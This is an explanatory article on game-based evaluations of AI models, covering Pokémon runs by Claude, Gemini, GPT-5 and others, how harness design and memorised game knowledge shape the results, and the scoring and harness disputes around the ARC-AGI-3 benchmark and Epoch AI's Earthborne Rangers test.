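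Bradshaw acknowledged that Claude was improving and thought it would get through the game easily if it could plan a little better. But he saw its poor planning and memory as signs that language models still lacked something basic, and felt that "some new paradigm" was needed if AI as capable as people was to arrive within two years. One commenter disagreed and thought that a single improvement in method might be enough. Another called the stream convincing evidence that language models were far from general intelligence, and added that success would not show otherwise, because the game was in the models' training data and the harness had guided them.

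Opus 4.7 finished the game without an obvious new paradigm. It was still a language model that read screenshots and relied on files of notes, so the stream was poor evidence that overcoming planning failures of this kind requires a fundamentally new method. The finish doesn't refute Bradshaw's broader claim, because completing a children's game after a year of attempts doesn't show that Claude can plan as well as a person. In the week of the launch, The Information had asked whether finishing the game would mean that general AI had arrived. Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, laughed and said that it would be "a lot closer". Hershey said that it would make him question some things. After Claude finished, the viewers who had followed it most closely credited many small improvements and said that Opus 4.7 was no great leap in intelligence. They may have changed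 their standard, but they had good reason to, because they had watched how much of the game a model could get through simply by persisting.

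## Other Pokémon runs: what the surrounding software and prior knowledge contributed

Other language models finished Pokémon games before Claude did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Pokémon Red*, in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Red* that August, nine months before Claude. Each model played through a different harness, and some harnesses helped much more than others, so the dates alone don't show that Claude was far behind. The models' training data also contained a great deal about the game. A headline about a model beating Pokémon may therefore describe the combined result of the model and the engineering around it, with some help from guides that people wrote decades ago.

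### Gemini's map and helpers

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini's play in March 2025. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers two complete runs. The first ended on 2 May after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness to address problems he had seen. The second began on 22 May with a finished harness that he left unchanged, and it took 406.5 hours. The model was a slightly newer version, but the time more likely halved because Gemini had all the aids from the start.

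Zhang describes these aids in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The last column of the table is an inference about what each one replaced.

| Aid | What it supplied | What Gemini would otherwise have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grid drawn over the screenshot | The boundaries of each square | Judge distances from the picture |
| Data from the game's memory | The character's position, the state of the team and details of the map | Read or work these out from the screen |
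| Text map that filled in during play | A record of every place Gemini had explored | Remember places that were no longer on screen |
| Pathfinder | A route through a complicated area | Plan the route in the middle of everything else |
| Boulder Puzzle Strategist | A sequence of pushes that solves the puzzle | Solve the puzzle as part of normal play |
| Guidance Gemini | A critique every 25 turns, with advice on what to do next | Notice that it was stuck |

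The last three aids were additional copies of Gemini with narrower instructions. Gemini did the reasoning in all three, but Zhang had worked out where the model needed a specialist. One of them handled only boulder puzzles, which later held up Claude Opus 4.6 for months. Zhang says Gemini could occasionally solve these puzzles without the helper, but less reliably.

Separate helpers may also have worked because they didn't have to process the whole history of the game. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) highlights a finding from Google's report that Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (fragments of words).

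Some viewers thought using the map was cheating. Zhang replied that people build a mental map as they play and that language models could not yet do so on their own. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* similarly describes the map as making up for a lack of spatial awareness. This is a reasonable argument for using the map to test how well Gemini plans. But a person has to make the mental map, and often gets it wrong, so a run with Zhang's map can't show whether Gemini finds its way as well as a person does.

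Reactions to Gemini's finish split much as they had over Claude. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, posted "What a finish!" PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* emphasised the 800 hours and a behaviour that Google's researchers called panic. When Gemini's Pokémon were low on health, its reasoning got worse, and it could fail to use Pathfinder for long stretches.

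### Why Gemini's lead over Claude proved little

In April 2025, during the first run, Logan Kilpatrick of Google announced that Gemini had won its fifth badge and that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". Julian Bradshaw, who had timed Claude's early play, examined that caveat in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* (2025). He concluded that nobody could tell which model was better, even though Gemini had got nearly twice as far through the game in about 68,000 actions as Claude had in 215,000.

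Gemini's harness gave it more detailed labels and the text map, which mattered because both models read the screen badly. Claude's harness had a tool that walked the character to any square Claude chose on the current screen, and Bradshaw thought this was arguably better than Pathfinder. A commenter disagreed because Claude still had to work out how to get around a wall towards something off the screen, whereas Pathfinder could plan a route across half a map if Gemini had already explored it.

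The commenter's view fits what happened in the Team Rocket Hideout, the maze that also stopped several versions of Claude. Gemini got so lost there that Zhang told it directly to stay on one floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. He added Pathfinder on 14 April, and Gemini then got through. Without it, Gemini might have been stuck there as long as Claude was, and Kilpatrick would have had much less progress to announce.

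Another commenter objected that Google had never claimed to be running a rigorous test, and that getting so far was an achievement for a model without special training. That fairly describes Gemini's progress, but it doesn't support the comparison with Claude, which Zhang himself told viewers not to make. A friend of Bradshaw's tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a simple harness, and all of them struggled to leave the first room. Small changes to such a harness helped a little. In *Research Notes*, for example, a tool for adding permanent labels to the map stopped Claude from forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center.

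At the other extreme, hand-written software can play the whole game without a language model. Bradshaw's readers pointed him to PokeBotBad, a bot that finished *Pokémon Red* in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017, faster than any person had at the time. A language model connected to similar software would also finish quickly, even if it contributed almost nothing.

Bradshaw estimated that a proper comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs and might take a year, by which time there would be new models. An easier method is to keep the harness the same and change only the model. Zhang did this later in 2025 with a race in *Pokémon Crystal*, which he wrote up in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while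 Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges. Each model had only one run, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Steps and hours from different harnesses

GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 35,000 to win three badges. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists these runs alongside a 173-hour finish by Gemini 3 Pro and argues that nobody can rank them, because the games, harnesses and measures all differed.

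Suppose two systems each have to walk 60 squares. System A's harness accepts one button press per step, and its model takes three seconds to choose each press, so the walk takes 60 steps and three minutes. System B's harness has a route-planning tool, and its model thinks for five minutes before calling it once, so the walk takes one step and about five minutes. System B uses fewer steps and System A takes less time, but neither measure shows which model is better at finding its way.

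Ranking players by steps can give a different order from ranking them by time, even when everyone plays under the same rules. In a contest that Karten and colleagues ran, the team that needed the fewest steps, 649, came fifth of six by time. The fastest team used 1,608 steps, but its program took each one much more quickly.

### Several models in one harness

That contest, the PokéAgent Challenge, ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and drew more than 100 teams. In one half, programs raced to beat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*, passing 15 set milestones. The game kept running while a program was thinking, so slow reasoning lengthened the run. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

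Karten and colleagues also ran five leading language models in their own harness, which divided the work among helpers for battles, puzzles and checking whether a goal was complete. They describe each harness by how it presents the game, which tools, memory and feedback it provides, and whether the model has had further training, so that readers can see what changed between two results.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
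|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied only on a language model and harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | Between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes |
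| Language models with no harness | Almost no progress |

The models needed the harness to finish the game and made no real progress without it. Their developers' coding software, such as Claude Code, did not work well because the models lost track of where they were in the game. Performance also varied widely between models using the same harness. A shared harness is not perfectly neutral, however, since its design may suit one model's habits better than another's.

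Heatz had a language model divide the route into small goals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them by trial and error, so the language model's contribution was mostly finished before the race began. The resulting system was about twice as fast as the average person. But the networks had practised this particular route and would need new training for the next part of the game.

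*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models in the same harness and counted the frames of *Pokémon Blue* each needed to win the first badge. Opus 5 took about 160,000, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,000 and Grok 4.6 477,000. The human record is about 40,000, or roughly 11 minutes of play.

Opus 5 therefore took about four times as long as the record. In *Emerald*, the average player took more than four times as long as the top speedrunner. If *Blue* is similar, Opus 5 may have played at roughly the pace of an ordinary person, at least by the game's clock. That clock advances only when the model acts, so it leaves out the time Opus 5 spent thinking.

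### Battles against people and other programs

In the other half of the PokéAgent Challenge, two players battled without seeing each other's full teams and chose their moves at the same time. Programs that specialise in battling won easily. The leading entries all used trained networks or a search through possible moves, and the organisers' strongest trained programs play about as well as top human players, though not better. Language models were far behind, partly because they ran out of time. The organisers have since added a separate ranking with much longer time limits.

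The harness also affected the results in Karten, Nguyen and Jin's *PokéChamp* (2025), which put a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, into software that looks a few turns ahead. The combined system won 64% of its battles against a bot that used OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Ranking the two models by that score would put them in the wrong order.

Battle results can also mislead because of how opponents are chosen. *PokeLLMon* (2024), which has "human-parity" in its subtitle, reports that its program won 48.57% of 105 games against people on a public ranking ladder. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, point out that the ladder pairs players of similar strength. Almost any player will win about half their games there unless they are far below human level. A win rate near 50%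 therefore rules out very weak play but doesn't establish parity with good players. Ladder ratings avoid the problem because they account for opponents' strength.

Karten and colleagues also asked whether ordinary benchmarks predict how well a language model battles. They added battling scores for 16 models to a table of results on 49 benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks rank models similarly, and two underlying factors account for 91% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 27% of the variation in battling scores. Karten and colleagues conclude that battling is nearly unrelated to what the benchmarks measure.

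That claim is too strong. The reported figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring sign, the correlations between battling and each benchmark averaged 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. With 16 models, chance alone would produce an average of only about 0.2. Benchmark scores do seem to help predict battling performance, but not well enough to reliably pick the winner. Every model also battled through a harness, and some of the unexplained variation may come from how well each model worked with its harness.

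### Fable 5 and the missing details

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Fable 5 had used a "minimal, vision-only harness" to finish *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*. According to the caption of a time-lapse video, the model had only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. If so, the main doubt about Gemini's runs doesn't apply to this one. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model to regular users* repeated the claim and contrasted it with the overlay that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed.

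Anthropic published very little else about the run. As qingze points out, it did not give the number of steps, the cost, the number of attempts or the code, and it did not define "minimal". A finish on the first attempt would be much more impressive than the best of 30. The code matters because developers use "vision-only" loosely. Only one of the nine public Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some of the others were described as relying on the screen but also gave the model the character's coordinates from the game's memory.

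qingze therefore wrote a harness of about 800 lines and tried the beginning of *FireRed*. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons or rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns the harness replaced the recent history with a summary that the model had written. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run stopped at a limit of 2,000 turns.

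This is good evidence that Fable 5 can make progress from screenshots, but it is one run through a small part of the game. qingze guesses that a whole game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars. The 2,000 turns covered about 19 minutes on the game's clock, however, and qingze estimates that a human playthrough takes 25 hours. Those figures imply that a whole game would take nearly 160,000 turns and cost about $5,800, and more if Fable 5 slowed down in the places where earlier models were stuck for weeks.

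### The guide in the training data

When qingze read the log, the run looked less like exploration. On turn 78, just after picking its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the rival would choose Charmander and start a battle, and that it should then collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City. The rival chose Charmander on the next turn. Oak's Parcel did not appear in the game for another 141 turns. Fable 5's notes also used the standard English names, although the game was a Chinese fan translation.

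Fable 5 was instructed not to rely on its memory of Pokémon, which is very hard for a model and would also be hard for a person who knew the game. Zhang's set-up had a similar limitation. He ruled out giving Gemini an outside walkthrough, to keep the run fair, but Guidance Gemini wrote one from what it had learned in training.

Memorised knowledge doesn't invalidate the claim that Fable 5 completed *FireRed*, just as a person who finishes *Pokémon Red* with a guidebook open has still finished it. But the fair comparison is with people who already know the plot, who finish faster than first-time players. The run is also weak evidence that Fable 5 could find its way through a game it knows nothing about, which is probably what many readers imagined.

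Knowing the plot doesn't fully explain success either. Earlier versions of Claude also knew *Red* from training data and still got stuck for days. Remembered information can even cause mistakes. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for tea in a game that required soda, because it had confused two versions of Pokémon. When Karten and colleagues let their program consult Pokémon websites, it sometimes did worse because it found contradictory advice or advice for a different version. They left the websites out of their tests.

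To see how much Fable 5's memory of *FireRed* had helped, qingze ran it in the same harness on a Chinese version of *Pokémon Crystal*. It never got past an early road, Route 29, in 763 turns that included several restarts. qingze attributes this to Fable 5 remembering *FireRed* in detail and *Crystal* only in outline. That is plausible, but *Crystal* also has a smaller, coarser picture, so the road may have been harder to see. One attempt at each game isn't enough to separate these explanations.

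Fujinuma and colleagues compared models more systematically on *Pokémon Blue* and *Tuxemon*, a little-known free game of the same type. They gave ten models a complete but slow list of button presses that reached the first gym and had each model try to shorten it. On *Blue*, no model saved more than 1%. On *Tuxemon*, the best two saved 6.9% and 5.9%, but four of the ten never submitted a version that reached the gym. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two games was −0.18, so doing well on *Blue* did not predict doing well on *Tuxemon*.

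Fujinuma and colleagues consider this consistent with memorisation, but it could also be chance. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, and a ranking based on savings of less than 1% is probably mostly noise. A better test would use a familiar Pokémon game with the map rearranged, so that a model following its memory would go the wrong way. qingze plans to try such a map next.

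### Two runs with Jev

In September 2026, two developers played Pokémon using Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI that could barely play on its own. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about each, picks one, and gives a figure for how confident it is. It does not write text or look at the screen. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Andrew Boyd's version finished the game on 23 September, after about a week.

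Jev had a lot of help. Claude Opus 5 watched the game's log and, when Jev got stuck, changed the options or their wording. Viewers sent tips, and the useful ones went into the options too. The project's log lists 474 changes to the harness, most of them responses to a particular failure. For example, Jev had walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes.

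Christian Mathiesen's version also read the game's memory, listed the legal options and let Jev pick one. In his first attempt, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left the first town. Comparing the two attempts gives the clearest evidence from any of these runs of what the harness contributed. An option such as "go to the gym" already includes the knowledge that the gym matters and a way of getting there, so Jev only had to choose it over the alternatives.

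In its headline, Tom's Hardware said that Jev had succeeded where chatbots "stalled for months", though it also mentioned Opus 5's coaching. The article compared Jev with Claude Opus 4.5, which had not finished the game by January. By September, Opus 4.7 had finished it, choosing its own buttons from screenshots. Jev had a much easier task, so finishing faster doesn't make it the better player.

Boyd could measure Jev's contribution by replacing Jev with a program that picks at random from the same lists. If the random program also finished, the harness would account for nearly all of the success, but if it made no progress, Jev's choices must have mattered. The Atari score also uses random play as a baseline.

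### When to measure the engineering too

For many purposes, the model and its engineering together are the right thing to measure. A business that buys an AI system gets both, and cares whether the system works and what it costs. Mathiesen estimated that Jev costs between $1 and $1.70 for 24 hours of play. If he only wants a finished game, it doesn't matter that Jev couldn't have finished it alone. The PokéAgent Challenge was also a contest in building systems, and Heatz deserved to win it for clever engineering.

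The combined result is a poor guide to how the model would do at something new. Most of Boyd's 474 changes were responses to failures in *Pokémon Red*, and someone would have to find and fix new failures in another game. General aids, such as a file for notes, carry over much better than a helper that only solves boulder puzzles. Developers who want to make a claim about the model should therefore finish the harness first, then test the model on a game they did not use while writing the harness. Zhang had stopped changing the harness by his second run, but he used the same game.

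It is harder to separate the harness's contribution from the model's when a model does the engineering. In 2025 one of Bradshaw's readers suggested letting the models write their own harnesses, but Bradshaw doubted that they understood their own weaknesses well enough. A year and a half later, Opus 5 was diagnosing Jev's mistakes and rewriting its options, though with help from Boyd and the viewers. If Opus 5 could do that without them, for a game nobody had prepared it for, the harness would count as part of Opus 5's performance, and Boyd's run would be better evidence about Opus 5 than about Jev.

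## ARC-AGI-3: scoring machines by the number of actions people need

Language models already know Pokémon from their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit started by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, tests how models learn unfamiliar games by designing new ones and keeping most of them private. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that counts how many actions a player needs to work out each game and win it. The best AI model at the time scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

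### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps the other 55 for a competition. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player presses one of a few keys or selects a square, and nothing changes until they act, so quick reactions don't help. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and how to reply.

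In the public game BP35, for example, gravity sometimes pulls the player upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. Players have to work out these rules by trying things. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 354 such rules across the 25 public games. Later levels add new rules or combine earlier ones.

The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar objects, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They were less strict about the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial.

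### What "100% solvable" means for one person

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They were members of the public, not selected for any special skill. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. Staff asked them to finish each game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The foundation discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

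About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that at least two people solved each game. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all, or that any one person has. The claim is also true partly because the foundation revised or dropped games that were too hard. If it had kept only games that at least one AI model could solve, AI would have solved 100% in the same sense.

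ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which the foundation made easier than the private ones. People completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one of the games solved it, but only two of the 14 who played BP35 did. Only ten of the 25 games had a success rate of at least 50%.

These figures may understate what the players could have done. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so many people seem to have given up long before the time limit. The bonus gave them a reason to, since a person stuck on a hard game could earn more by switching to an easier one.

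### The formula

For each level, the human baseline h is the number of actions that the median player needed, counting only players who completed the level. If their number is even, the baseline is the slower of the two in the middle, so on a level that only two people completed, it comes from the slower one. If a machine completes the level in a actions, its score is:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

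A level the machine does not complete scores zero. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very efficient play on early levels cannot make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The maximum score for a level is 115%, according to both the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation, but the formula printed in the paper would allow 132% because it applies the limit before squaring.

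If people need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions for the five levels of a game and a machine completes each level with twice as many, the machine scores (1/2)², or 25%, on every level. Its game score is therefore also 25%, even though it finished the game. The table compares this machine with others.

| Levels completed | Actions compared with the human baseline | Completion rate | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
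| All five | The same | 100% | 100% |
| All five | One and a half times as many | 100% | 44% |
| All five | Twice as many | 100% | 25% |
| All five | Five times as many | 100% | 4% |
| First four | The same | 80% | 67% |
| First three | The same | 60% | 40% |

A machine that finishes the game with twice the human number of actions scores less than one that never gets past the third level. The foundation squared the ratio of human to machine actions because the slower machine would otherwise get 50%, which it considered too generous. Counting actions is easier to justify than squaring the ratio, because it penalises the sheer persistence that got Claude through parts of *Pokémon Red*.

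Comparing "100%" for people directly with "below 1%" for machines is misleading, because the human figure is the share of games that at least two people completed, while the machine figure is an average score from a formula that includes efficiency. The Decoder warned at the launch that people and machines were on different scales. The online commenter momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. From the foundation's graphs, momom2 estimated that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI later put the average tester at 48% on the public games.

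The gap exists mostly because models failed to complete levels, not because the formula penalizes them for completing levels slowly. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Every completed level therefore earns at least 4% of its possible credit, so a model with a total score of 0.5% can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

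### From 0.37% to 30%

In the March version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 0.37%. The human baseline was then the second-best player on each level. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on 14 April and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. The foundation had found a level where one early choice, made without enough information, could rule out the shortest solution, so a player measured against the second-best human could lose much of the score through bad luck. The paper's April revision gives the highest score at release as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini at 0.40%.

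The first large gain came on 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model scored 30.16% on the semi-private games. The model also completed five public games that no model had beaten, bringing the total to six of the 25, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and its GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%. Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's poor play to the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the private reasoning that had led to it. It also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew past 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out again why it had made those moves.

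OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of deleting the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The higher score can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, because the public games are easier. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that its official scores use the same set-up for every company to make the comparison fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether the foundation had used an outdated OpenAI interface.

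### Astra's two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra were the two from OpenAI's July experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings.

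| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the gain at that setting probably came mostly from how the adapter stored the record of play. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

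Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done the same. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold gain in less than three months of public releases and tests.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* made a different mistake when it wrote that critics attributed Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization". For ARC-AGI-3, the adapter's advantage was memory. The foundation describes nothing in the adapter that is specific to these games, whereas Gemini's Pokémon harness had a helper just for boulder puzzles. Game-specific harnesses exist for ARC-AGI-3 too. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at zero on another game, BP35.

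Astra's score on the Standard harness is more useful for ranking it against other companies' models, since they all use that harness. The adapter is fairer in one important respect for comparing Astra with people, because a person remembers the plan behind the last move. Someone who had to forget their thoughts after every action and continue from short notes would probably play much worse. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of result and labels the harness used for each.

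### What "human parity" covers

In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said there that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". In the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI's Japanese translation changed Kamradt's "our" baseline to one that OpenAI had set, which made the comparison sound less independent than it was.

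"Parity" understates the machine's performance compared with everyone the foundation tested, because they failed to finish most of their attempts at the easier public games, and the baseline leaves out people who failed a level. It may overstate the machine's performance compared with the best first-time players, because the baseline is only the median of those who succeeded. The 99.9% score doesn't settle this, because a level score reaches its maximum once a machine uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A machine that used half as many actions as the baseline would get the same score.

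The score also excludes cost, and a model's reasoning doesn't count as an action. Astra needed less experience of the games than most people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received a base payment of about $13 per game.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as many actions as people do. The foundation had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games. If the finding is right, squaring the ratio affects these models' scores less than the table of examples suggests. Their scores depend mainly on whether they work out the rules.

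OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite goal, so they leave out much of what people have to learn elsewhere.

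The foundation can consistently treat low scores on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence against AGI and deny that a high score would prove it. If an AGI would have to do well on the test, failing counts against a system, but passing shows only that it has met one requirement. A critic could still accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts, because it had earlier described its human data as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. The foundation says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its earlier use of low scores is more doubtful, because the official harness had withheld a kind of memory that every human tester had. Some models that scored near zero could probably have done much better with it.

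### How unfamiliar the games are

Astra could not have read about the semi-private games, but it could have trained on similar ones. The foundation warns in its paper that a developer could generate huge numbers of lookalike games and train a model on them. It suspects something like this happened with the older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. One sign is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tasks' usual colour codes in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the private games different enough from the public ones that such training would help less. No comparable sign has emerged for Astra, but only OpenAI knows what it was trained on.

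Liu and colleagues looked more closely at how people and models learn the public games. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud, collected 144 successful human runs, and compared those runs with published runs by language models in several harnesses. Both people and models often used analogies. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire. New games can therefore resemble old ones, so a player who knows more games has more comparisons to draw on.

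Models also recognised a rule before seeing it operate in 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 4% for people. People more often settled for a rough description, such as that an enemy follows the player, and used it before they knew the details. Such descriptions appeared in half of the successful human runs and 14% of the successful model runs. Part of this difference may come from the records, because people talked while they played and the models wrote. Liu and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to label most of the material, though when they checked 100 of the labels for recognised rules, 97 were correct.

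They conclude that models in good harnesses have nearly exhausted the public games and that researchers need harder tests. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception matters more than planning for scores on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had concluded in March that perception wasn't the limit for leading models, because Opus 4.6, given the right harness, could solve a game it had previously failed. One solved game doesn't show that the same is true of the others. The limit may also be different for the small systems in the foundation's competition, which must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours.

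### Earthborne Rangers and learning from practice

ARC-AGI-3 gives a player one chance to learn each game. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI had models play the same game repeatedly. It chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure game about exploring a wilderness, which is played with cards and requires little spatial reasoning. The test covers the opening part, which has 21 objectives and takes a person two to four hours.

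The models receive the rulebook, the map and a database of the cards. They play 10 or 30 times and may take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs count, so a model with 30 has 24 to experiment with. In the July 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved very little, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives that an expert player had completed. Newer models started with higher scores than models from a year earlier, but they did not learn faster.

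Most of their losses came from an element called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when none are left. The expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and lasts about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and lasted about 7.7. On a scale like the Atari one, with random play at 0% and the expert at 100%, the two models would score 48% for fatigue but only 25% for the number of rounds.

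The models also experimented very little. A player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might earn twice as much as the worst. Each model used a single one of the 32 basic deck types in at least half of its practice runs, and Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1. When Epoch gave the models a strategy guide, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific steps helped more. The models could evidently use some good advice that they had failed to work out themselves.

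The expert score of 20 comes from one experienced player, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. Epoch AI guesses that new players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives, mostly towards the lower end, and expects the models' first attempts to be better than many beginners'. But the test measures improvement with practice, and nobody has yet published how much ordinary people improve over ten playthroughs. The results therefore show that these models barely learned from practice, but not how much less they learned than a typical person would.

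Epoch also acknowledges that a different harness might improve the models' play. In a few trials, code execution and the companies' own coding software made no significant difference. The possibility is still hard to dismiss, because two memory settings improved Sol's results.

### Working out the rules and getting better

In ARC-AGI-3, the rules are hidden but fairly few, and a player who works them out has usually done the hardest part. Completing a level also confirms that the player is on the right track. In *Earthborne Rangers*, the player can read the rules at the start but has to learn which of the many permitted choices tend to work. A poor deck may hurt the player's progress over several hours, and the player then has to distinguish its effects from those of bad luck and careless turns.

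A model could be excellent at the first kind of learning and poor at the second, so Astra's score doesn't contradict Epoch's findings. But the score doesn't show that such a split exists, because Epoch's July results included neither Astra nor Opus 5. GPT-5.5, which was tested on both, did badly at ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and didn't improve at the board game. To find out whether Astra is different, Epoch could run it for 30 playthroughs with the memory features it had in the adapter, and have some first-time human players complete at least ten playthroughs each.

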